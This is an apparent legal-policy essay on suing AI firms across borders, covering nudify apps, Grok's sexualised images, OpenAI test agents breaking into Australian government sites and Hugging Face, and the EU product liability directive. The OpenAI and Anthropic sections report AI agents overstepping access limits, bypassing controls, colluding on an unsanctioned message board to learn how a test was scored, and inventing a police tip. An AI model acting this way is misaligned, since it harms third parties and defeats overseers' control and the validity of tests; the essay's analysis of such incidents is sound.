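The victim's case for jurisdiction in New Jersey would be stronger if she could show that ClothOff sold image credits to people in the state. It isn't enough that she lives there or that people there can open the website. A federal rule may also help her. If no state's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign company, a court hearing a claim under federal law can count the company's dealings with the whole United States. Vogt relies partly on federal laws, so sales to Americans in any state could count, as could the TikTok advertisement included in the complaint.

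xAI can hardly raise this defence in California, where it has its headquarters. In January 2026 a South Carolina woman sued it in federal court in Northern California after Grok publicly posted an altered picture of her in a bikini, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. She sued on behalf of other victims as well.

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) reviewed 559 American federal court opinions involving AI, issued between 2006 and April 2026. They found that many cases may be decided on threshold questions, without the court considering what the AI system did. These questions include personal jurisdiction, standing (which requires a concrete injury) and contract terms that send disputes to private arbitration. Yu and Hutson say such defences can be decisive, particularly for cross-border services.

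It did not count how often defendants raised or won these arguments, so it cannot show how many claims fail because of a border. It does show how rarely injuries reach a written federal opinion. Only 38 of the opinions mainly concerned harmful conduct, such as negligence or causing distress, while 217 concerned the use of AI in litigation, such as filings written with AI. These figures also leave out the victims with the worst prospects. A case that stalls because nobody can find the defendant may never produce an opinion, and a victim whose lawyer expects that may never sue.

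New rights to sue would not solve this problem. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The DEFIANCE Act, a further bill, would let victims sue whoever made the images. It would help victims sue a classmate or an American company, but a victim of ClothOff would still have to serve court papers on someone in Minsk.

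### San Francisco and the companies around the apps

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nudes, reportedly including ClothOff. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named Sol Ecom, Briver, Itai Tech, two companies with Estonian legal forms, one individual and up to 50 unidentified defendants. An American or Estonian company is much easier to serve with a lawsuit than an anonymous operator. Several of the sites later went offline or stopped serving Californians, but the number of closed sites overstates the success if their operators can open others. By July 2025 ClothOff's owner had at least ten similar services.

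On 16 July 2026, Chiu then sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). By 18 July, Apple had removed several nudify apps (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). Both companies had refused Berlin's request to remove DeepSeek, but an app that undresses strangers is much harder to defend. Chiu could also sue both companies in their home state.

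An app store has no power over a website, though, and ClothOff has survived bans by companies that, according to New Jersey 101.5, include X, Discord, Google and YouTube. It had more than three million users in November 2024. PayPal repeatedly banned sites that handled ClothOff's payments, and a researcher found that ClothOff had disguised these payments by sending them through fake websites.

Losing a supplier can still shut a site down. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it. Journalists were investigating the site at the time, which may have prompted the provider to withdraw. The site had already blocked British visitors in April 2024, after Britain proposed a law against making such images.

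Damages alone are unlikely to deter a business like ClothOff, because an effective safeguard would remove most of what it sells. *Der Spiegel* put its annual budget at about €3m. Suppose it earns that much and does €50m of harm a year, or €50,000 to each of 1,000 people. If there were a 6% chance that it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay €3m and might as well close. But if it keeps only €500,000 where a court could seize it, it expects to lose €30,000, so it has a strong incentive to keep its money out of courts' reach.

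### Which models do the apps use?

Nobody outside ClothOff has established which model it uses. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several other apps use ClothOff's technology through an API, which lets one program use another. Indicator says this would be a big revelation if the plaintiff could confirm it through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. If it is confirmed, a single court order against ClothOff could affect all of those apps.

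Other victims also have difficulty identifying the companies involved. Parents and daughters in Pennsylvania sued a private school over images of at least 59 girls, along with "several unnamed artificial intelligence companies", according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The plaintiffs in another American case say an app called CreatorCore used models labelled "Bytedance" and "WAN", which it got through the hosting company fal. They could not tell whether the labels identified the developers or were just names the host had chosen.

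*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that some plaintiffs have sued developers directly, alleging that people used tools from SpaceXAI and Stability AI to make sexual images of them as children. The suit does not show that nudify apps generally run on Stability's open-weight models. But if the plaintiffs can prove which model made an image, they have a defendant they can find, even if the app's operator has disappeared. If the model is open-weight, the developer can then argue that someone else removed the safeguards.

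### The Grok images

People began using Grok to undress women in photographs by May 2025. In late December the practice spread rapidly on X, where a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini" and Grok would post the result publicly. Estimates of the scale used quite different methods:

- Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis.
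- An analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- A 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined.
- AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 800 items recovered from Grok's separate website and app. Almost 10% showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual acts.

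The hourly figure would amount to about 160,000 images a day, but the count was made during heavy press coverage of the trend, so it cannot be projected over months. It also included bikini pictures, which many laws treat differently from nudes. The 800 recovered items were not a random sample, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about Grok's output as a whole. But the images were much more extreme than those on X, which suggests that counts of public posts missed the most extreme material.

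| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors | |
| 5–6 January | Ofcom contacts X; Ireland's media regulator consults the European Commission | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister raises a possible ban on X; Japan summons X's local subsidiary | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
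| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | xAI says X users can no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| 15–16 January | Ashley St. Clair sues; campaigners write to Apple and Google; the Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia lift their blocks | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools |
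| 1 February | Indonesia restores access | |
| 16 March | Three Tennessee teenagers sue in California | |
| By 19 March | | The image tool on Grok's website and app is for subscribers only |

The restrictions were weaker than they sounded. After 9 January, people without a subscription could still alter pictures with X's editing button or on Grok's own website and app. After 14 January, verified X users and people using the website and app could still make the images. The company also said it would block some images only in countries where they were illegal, so protection would depend on local law. In June, people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok.

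### St. Clair and the Texas clause

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said that Grok users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one of her as a child. She sued xAI in a New York state court. The company moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that the terms of service she had accepted required her to bring her claim there.

A term like this, called a forum clause, sends disputes to a court the company chose in advance, and American judges usually enforce it. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court held a couple from Washington State to a clause printed on their cruise ticket, so the wife had to pursue her injury claim in Florida. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Court told federal courts to honour valid clauses in all but exceptional cases.

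St. Clair's best argument is that her injury came from other people giving Grok her pictures, not from her own use of it. xAI can reply that its broadly written terms cover any dispute connected with its services. It may make the same argument against the South Carolina woman, since she had posted her photograph on X. A victim with no account never agreed to the terms and should be able to ignore them. EU consumers can generally sue a company in their own country if it directs its business there, whatever its terms say.

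The clause makes smaller claims too expensive to bring, although a Texas court can still make xAI pay. A woman with a 50% chance of winning $40,000 has an expected award of $20,000. She might sue if it cost her $15,000 in New York, but not if travel and a second set of lawyers raised the cost to $25,000. A group claim can spread the cost, unless the terms also forbid group claims.

### What made xAI act?

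On 9 January xAI was most likely responding to publicity and to fear of what regulators would do next, since no country had yet blocked Grok and no one had sued over the January images. The order of events doesn't show how much each mattered, because French ministers and Ofcom were also reacting to the publicity. The change on 14 January is even harder to explain. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation, and California announced its own that day.

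The best evidence that blocking worked comes from the Philippines, which blocked Grok after xAI had announced the general restrictions and lifted the block within a week, when the company promised to remove specific tools. Malaysia's case is less clear because xAI may have already announced the safeguards that satisfied it. Neither country needed to collect a fine or serve papers in America, and both could restore access as a reward for compliance.

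The app stores' influence is uncertain. Neither Apple nor Google is known to have removed Grok, and the campaigners' public letters came a day after the second restriction, but either company may have warned xAI privately. The lawsuits came too late to explain either January change, unless xAI was anticipating them. The March restriction came no more than three days after the Tennessee teenagers' suit, but xAI also had a commercial reason to limit a popular feature to subscribers.

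The formal inquiries have been slower. The European Commission opened one in late January, and the British and Irish privacy regulators followed in February. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, which they could not have done if X had no offices in France. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law, and a British member of parliament, Jess Asato, sued SpaceXAI for misuse of private information over fake images of her. None of the British, Irish or EU inquiries was known to have led to a fine by the summer.

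All this pressure came after the harm. xAI was far easier to sue than ClothOff's owner, yet Grok produced many more images in early January than the specialist sites did. One likely reason is that the law on making such pictures was unsettled, particularly for those showing people in bikinis or transparent clothes, so even a company with plenty of assets had little to fear from a court. Britain brought its offence of creating intimate images with AI into force only during the scandal. Canadian legislators were still arguing in April about which "nearly nude" pictures the law should cover.

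Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it, according to Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). Critics reasonably object that the law's definition of "intimate parts" includes the inner thigh and that the law applies even if the person in the picture consented, as Techdirt's *nudification* page explains. In September a judge ruled against xAI because it had waited almost three months to claim urgent harm. The ruling did not resolve the free-speech objection, so xAI may still defeat the law. ClothOff's operators don't need to challenge it while they remain out of Minnesota's reach.

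## OpenAI's agents in Australian government systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into Australian government systems while OpenAI was still training and testing it. No customer was using the model, whereas ClothOff and Grok made harmful images because people asked for them. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, which was experimental and had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. One of its tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it entered a non-public part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

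The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It is also the clearest case so far of a frontier model causing harm in one country while its developer was testing it in another. The direct harm was small, and OpenAI is unlikely to have to pay for it, mainly for reasons other than the harm having occurred abroad.

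### From June to November

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. News reports often give different dates for the same event because eastern Australia is at least 17 hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Eastern Australia | San Francisco | Event |
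|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 18 June, 11 a.m.–noon | The model enters the Medicare statistics website |
| By 12 August | By 11 or 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 9 September, 9.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 10 September, 9.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email |
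| 23 or 24 September | 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reveals the breach in New York |
| 29 September | 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | 5 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
| 10 November | 9 November | The government announces plans for a regulator |

OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia what it had found, and then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

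OpenAI took longer to inform other agencies, telling the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the models obtained

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's description of what happened at four agencies:

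- **Services Australia:** the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and left files of its own.
- **Victorian Department of Health:** agents found an exposed access key and retrieved aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible.
- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research:** a model used a public crime map to obtain settings and logs from the system behind it.
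- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. The statistics they did download appear to have been public.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had obtained any individual's medical or crime records. Albanese described the effect on personal privacy as minor. OpenAI later disclosed an incident involving the New South Wales national parks service, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth government site.

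Most of this information comes from OpenAI, whose account changed. In its email of 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials at Services Australia. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) points out that neither side had released the agent's activity logs by late September. Martin also found that archived code from the website directed visitors to a data source that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the usual sense. Three days later, OpenAI apologised and accepted that the model had gained access it was not supposed to have, which weakened that doubt.

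### Had OpenAI broken any Australian law?

Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly. The Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties.

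Australia's federal computer-crime offences can cover conduct that takes place entirely abroad if its result occurs in Australia, so the country's power to make rules extended to OpenAI's test. Intent is harder to establish than jurisdiction, because the basic offence requires a person to cause access to restricted data intentionally, knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had set a harmless research question and, by the company's account, only learned about two months later what the model had done. The model may have pursued its goal deliberately, but it is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it and has no established way to attribute its state of mind to the company.

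A company can commit such an offence if its senior managers authorised or permitted the conduct, or if its culture encouraged or tolerated it. Prosecutors might argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by giving agents with reduced safeguards access to the internet. That argument would be new, and the June incident is a poor case for it because it happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim that a similar incident today was a surprise. The data may also not have been restricted. If the website sent visitors to it without asking for a password, even a human visitor might have committed no crime.

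Privacy law protects information about identifiable people, which normally excludes aggregate statistics. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy. The law firm Sparke Helmore notes in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that a claimant could use court procedures to get more information about a breach. In the Medicare case, however, the model is not known to have invaded any individual's privacy. Even if it had copied patients' records, the patients would have had to prove that the invasion was intentional or reckless, so ordinary carelessness by OpenAI would not have been enough.

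A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Services Australia could argue that OpenAI carelessly gave the model internet access without adequate controls. An Australian court could probably hear the claim because the damage occurred in Australia. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages, and OpenAI has plenty of assets to pay one. But the agency's main loss was probably the staff time it spent investigating and repairing the website, and courts are cautious about compensating financial losses when nobody has suffered an injury or damage to property.

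If the investigation cost A$1m and the agency had a 30% chance of recovering the money, OpenAI's expected liability would be A$300,000. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day, so the expected liability would be less than the cost of one day of review.

Contract law offers even less help. Sparke Helmore advises organisations to protect themselves with strong contract terms, which makes sense when they buy an AI service, but Services Australia was not a party to this test. It might rely on its website's terms of use, but it would have to show that a model browsing the site could accept them on OpenAI's behalf.

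The same incident at an agency in Texas would raise many of these difficulties, so the border explains only part of Australia's weak position. Services Australia knew about the incident only because OpenAI told it. If a developer finds an incident and doesn't disclose it, the victim may never know to ask which country's law applies.

### The government's review

In September, Albanese's government commissioned a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not publish the full report at first, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, describes OpenAI's cooperation since its first email as constructive, but calls the timing and method of that first disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the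 government's procedures were suited to malicious attacks, not to a new kind of incident like this one.

They recommend that the government consider a legal duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time. The duty would cover cyber incidents caused by agents, as well as misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developer intended. They also suggest protecting developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how government agencies can use the information companies share about cyber attacks.

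Parliament could encourage developers to report incidents by penalising those that don't or by protecting those that do. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20m in penalties and bad publicity, and that a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, at the same cost. Hiding it then costs $6m on average, so the developer keeps quiet. An added penalty of about $47m for failing to report would make reporting the cheaper choice. So would protection that cut the cost of reporting to $5m. Developers would accept protection more readily, but it would lower the expected cost of an incident from $6m to $5m and so slightly weaken the incentive to prevent one. The extra penalty would strengthen that incentive by raising the expected cost to $20m.

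The reviewers also want Australia to "maximise leverage" over developers by continuing to encourage them to do research and training there. This advice supports the developers' side in the copyright dispute, though the reviewers give it for safety reasons.

### A "failure to prevent" offence

The eighth recommendation is to consider changing the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of AI regulations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes another, a new offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the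 computer was loaded".

Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when an employee or contractor pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. An equivalent offence for AI would work much like negligence, since a developer that took reasonable steps would not be punished. It could give developers a strong reason to take those steps, provided they can tell in advance what courts will consider reasonable.

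Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* quotes two academics on the proposal. Michael Duffy of Monash University expected it would be difficult to prove fault and to determine whether a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be "much more useful", and compared them with workplace safety law, which reserves criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety.

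The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Setting fines as a percentage of revenue would largely solve that problem. Executives who live in California would also be hard to prosecute. The United States generally extradites people only for conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and US law has no obvious equivalent of the proposed offence. As with Clearview's managers, the threat would matter mainly to executives who travelled abroad.

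### Rules for companies that want to operate in Australia

The government plans to put its AI standards into law in 2027 and create a regulator to enforce them. Frontier developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, keep up with changes to the standards and report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the industry department's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not said how large they will be.

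According to ABC News, the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Compliance would therefore be a condition of market access. OpenAI has Australian customers and has discussed building a training centre there, so it has a commercial reason to comply. But its model needed only an internet connection to enter the Medicare website. A developer with no Australian customers could cause the same harm and ignore the regulator, much as Clearview has ignored regulators in Europe.

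Australia has also been working on a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government promised it in November 2024, and it was still on a list of AI safety priorities in July 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The proposal targets services that people use, such as social media, so it is a poor fit for a model that breaks into a website during a private test. If only a regulator can enforce the duty, injured users will get no damages from it. A right to sue would help them, but it would probably not have helped Services Australia.

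### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Australian incidents because of a much larger one in July 2026, when its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The independent AI evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. It found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

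California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Duffy expected foreseeability to be one of the difficult points in Australia, so evidence from the California case could help victims elsewhere.

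California's main advantage is that OpenAI is based there, so a Californian judge can order the company to change how it tests models and punish it for disobeying. An order to keep test agents off the live internet would protect Australian websites as well as American ones, because it would apply to the tests themselves rather than to users in one country. But foreigners would not be guaranteed this protection, because California's lawyers represent California and could accept a settlement that protected only American systems. Any civil penalties would normally go to public funds, not to Services Australia.

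Advocacy groups have also sued five AI developers. In an American federal court, such a group must show a concrete injury to itself or its members, so it would have difficulty seeking compensation for a foreign government agency. The case could still help foreigners if it led the developers to change how they build or test their models.

A foreign victim could sue in the United States, but would meet some of the same obstacles as in Australia. The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers some computers abroad and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. However, it generally requires intentional access and rules out claims for negligent software design. A victim could instead sue for negligence under ordinary state law, but California's courts are also wary of compensating purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019),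 the state's highest court refused to compensate businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but suffered no injury or property damage.

### The EU and the exemption for research

On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Such a fine on OpenAI would be easier to collect than those imposed on Clearview, because OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin.

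The Commission may lack power over the tests themselves. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers consider them exempt as research. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work before they reach the market. The model that entered the Medicare website seems to fit this description, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

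The weaker of two replies is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the government website was live. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent breaking into a website does not fit that definition well. A better reply is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would have much less effect if all development were exempt.

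The third reply comes from the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. If an experimental agent is a version of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission can therefore argue that the provider's duties cover it. The argument is weaker for an entirely new model. The text of the exemption gives the companies a serious defence, although it would be strange for the rules to be weakest for models that had not yet received their full safeguards.

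### Why OpenAI changed its safeguards

OpenAI made or announced its changes in stages:

- **After the July attack,** it began reviewing earlier training and testing for other incidents.
- **By 28 September,** it had added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. It also promised a taskforce of outside experts in Australia, which was to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year, and credits to help governments and businesses with cyber defence.
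- **At the October hearing,** Kwon said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It was extending its review back to November 2025 and would do more monitoring while training new models.

Liability does little to explain this timing. No Australian had sued, and California's case came seven weeks after the apology. OpenAI may have expected a claim over Hugging Face as early as July, which would have been a reason to look for other victims and notify them promptly, but it was slow to do so.

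The technical changes were probably mainly a response to the July attack itself. An agent that breaks out to learn how a test is scored invalidates the test, so OpenAI had a good reason to contain its agents even if it never expected to pay anyone. It might have made many of the same changes without any pressure from Australia.

Publicity best explains OpenAI's apology and its promises about notification. OpenAI had been slow to tell Services Australia about the breach, but it apologised five days after Albanese revealed it and sent a senior executive to Sydney in less than two weeks. Australians were already wary of AI. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports an August survey in which 44% saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity.

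Fear of regulation is hard to separate from concern about reputation, because ministers were discussing new laws and possible police action within days of the disclosure, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. That may have been sincere, but it was also an easy concession because the government was likely to require reporting anyway.

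Concern about reputation also encourages companies to make promises that outsiders struggle to check. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He could not say what customers had done with its models, because Anthropic does not keep some customers' data. He said Anthropic would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days after the hearing, the company disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

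## The EU's new product liability law: a defendant inside the market

Clearview and DeepSeek have no assets in Europe for regulators or victims to seize. The EU has tried to address this problem in advance for injuries caused by defective products. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and often lets a victim claim from a company inside the EU when the manufacturer is outside it. It applies to products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026.

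A 1985 directive already made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new directive covers software, and its recitals include software that people use over the internet without downloading, such as a hosted chatbot.

The old rules still govern products that were on the market before the change, so the new law covers a model released in January but not one released in November. Developers replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, so courts will probably have to decide when an update counts as a new product.

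### What a victim has to prove

The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, any ability it has to keep learning after release, and cybersecurity requirements. Deciding what safety people can expect from a chatbot may be much like deciding how careful its developer should have been, in which case the law would be less strict than "liability without fault" sounds.

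An outsider can rarely show what went wrong inside a model. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

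If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule is especially useful when a developer keeps its records abroad. A German court cannot seize training records in San Francisco, but it can presume a defect if the developer withholds them. An Irish subsidiary might reply that it doesn't have the records, so claimants have good reason to sue the parent company too.

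A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since models often behave in ways their developers did not expect. A manufacturer can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that was still under its control. A hosted model normally remains under the developer's control. The developer's terms of service cannot limit what it owes an injured person.

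### What the law covers and leaves out

Only people can claim, not companies or public agencies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data not used for work.

The old law's €500 threshold for property damage disappears, as Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes.

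The list omits many of the harms that AI companies are most likely to cause. The doctor whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster could not claim for a damaged reputation, and Clearview's targets could not claim for a loss of privacy. Someone whose only loss is money cannot claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

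The directive would not have helped Services Australia even if it had been a European agency, because an agency is not a person and because OpenAI never put the model on the market. A woman whose classmate made a sexual deepfake of her might have a claim against the company behind the tool if a doctor diagnosed psychological harm. The classmate's part would not reduce the company's liability, but the woman would still have to persuade a court that a tool that makes such images on request is defective.

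### Who has to pay

Article 8 sets out whom a victim can claim from:

1. **The manufacturer**, wherever it is based. This includes a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. The maker of a defective component, such as a model inside an app, can be liable as well.
2. **The importer**, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. This is whoever first places the foreign product on the EU market.
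3. **The authorised representative**, also if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The victim can sue the importer, the representative and the manufacturer together.
4. **The fulfilment service provider**, if the EU has neither an importer nor a representative. This is a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.
5. **The distributor**, such as a shop, if the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU. The distributor can avoid liability by naming one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.
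6. **The online platform**, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform itself, or a seller under its control, was supplying the product.

A victim can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Wang and colleagues describe how responsibility for a general-purpose AI product is hard to assign because so many companies contribute to it, and this rule removes part of that problem. If none of the liable companies can pay, a government may compensate the victim through a public scheme, but does not have to.

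### How many countries are ready

A directive generally gives people rights against companies only once a member state has put it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three of the 27 states as having done so by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, so at least four parliaments have now passed such laws. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules apply from 9 December.

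Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. An Austrian injured by a new AI product would have to rely on the old national law, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as the old wording allowed. The victim might also be able to sue Austria for implementing the directive late. Ireland was among the seven states at an early stage, but this matters mainly to people injured there, because the law of the victim's country normally governs a product claim.

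Member states are supposed to adopt the same rules, with few exceptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions, which may conflict with the directive.

### One injured user, three developers

Suppose a man in Leipzig who takes blood thinners asks an AI model released in 2027 whether to stop taking them before having a tooth removed. The model wrongly tells him to stop for two weeks. He has a stroke and suffers €200,000 of damage.

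Bad advice may not make software defective. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive's recitals keep this distinction by excluding information and the content of media files from product liability.

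A developer will argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The man can reply that the software produced the answer, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. He has the better argument if the company sold the app as a medical adviser, because the app's function is then to give safe advice. The result is harder to predict for a general chatbot that tells users to consult a doctor.

Suppose he has a 40% chance of winning, no matter who made the model. The table compares his position in three versions of the case. The chances of payment are guesses, because no court has applied the new law yet.

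| Who supplies the model? | Court | Law | Best defendant | Chance of payment if he wins | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer with an Irish subsidiary | German | German | The subsidiary, along with its parent | 95% | 38% |
| A Chinese app company with no EU presence | German | German | The Chinese company, unless a representative or app store is liable | 5% | 2% |
| A German firm running an open-weight model | German | German | The German firm | 70% | 28% |

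A German court can hear all three cases because the injury happened in Germany, and German law applies because he lives there and the companies offered the product there.

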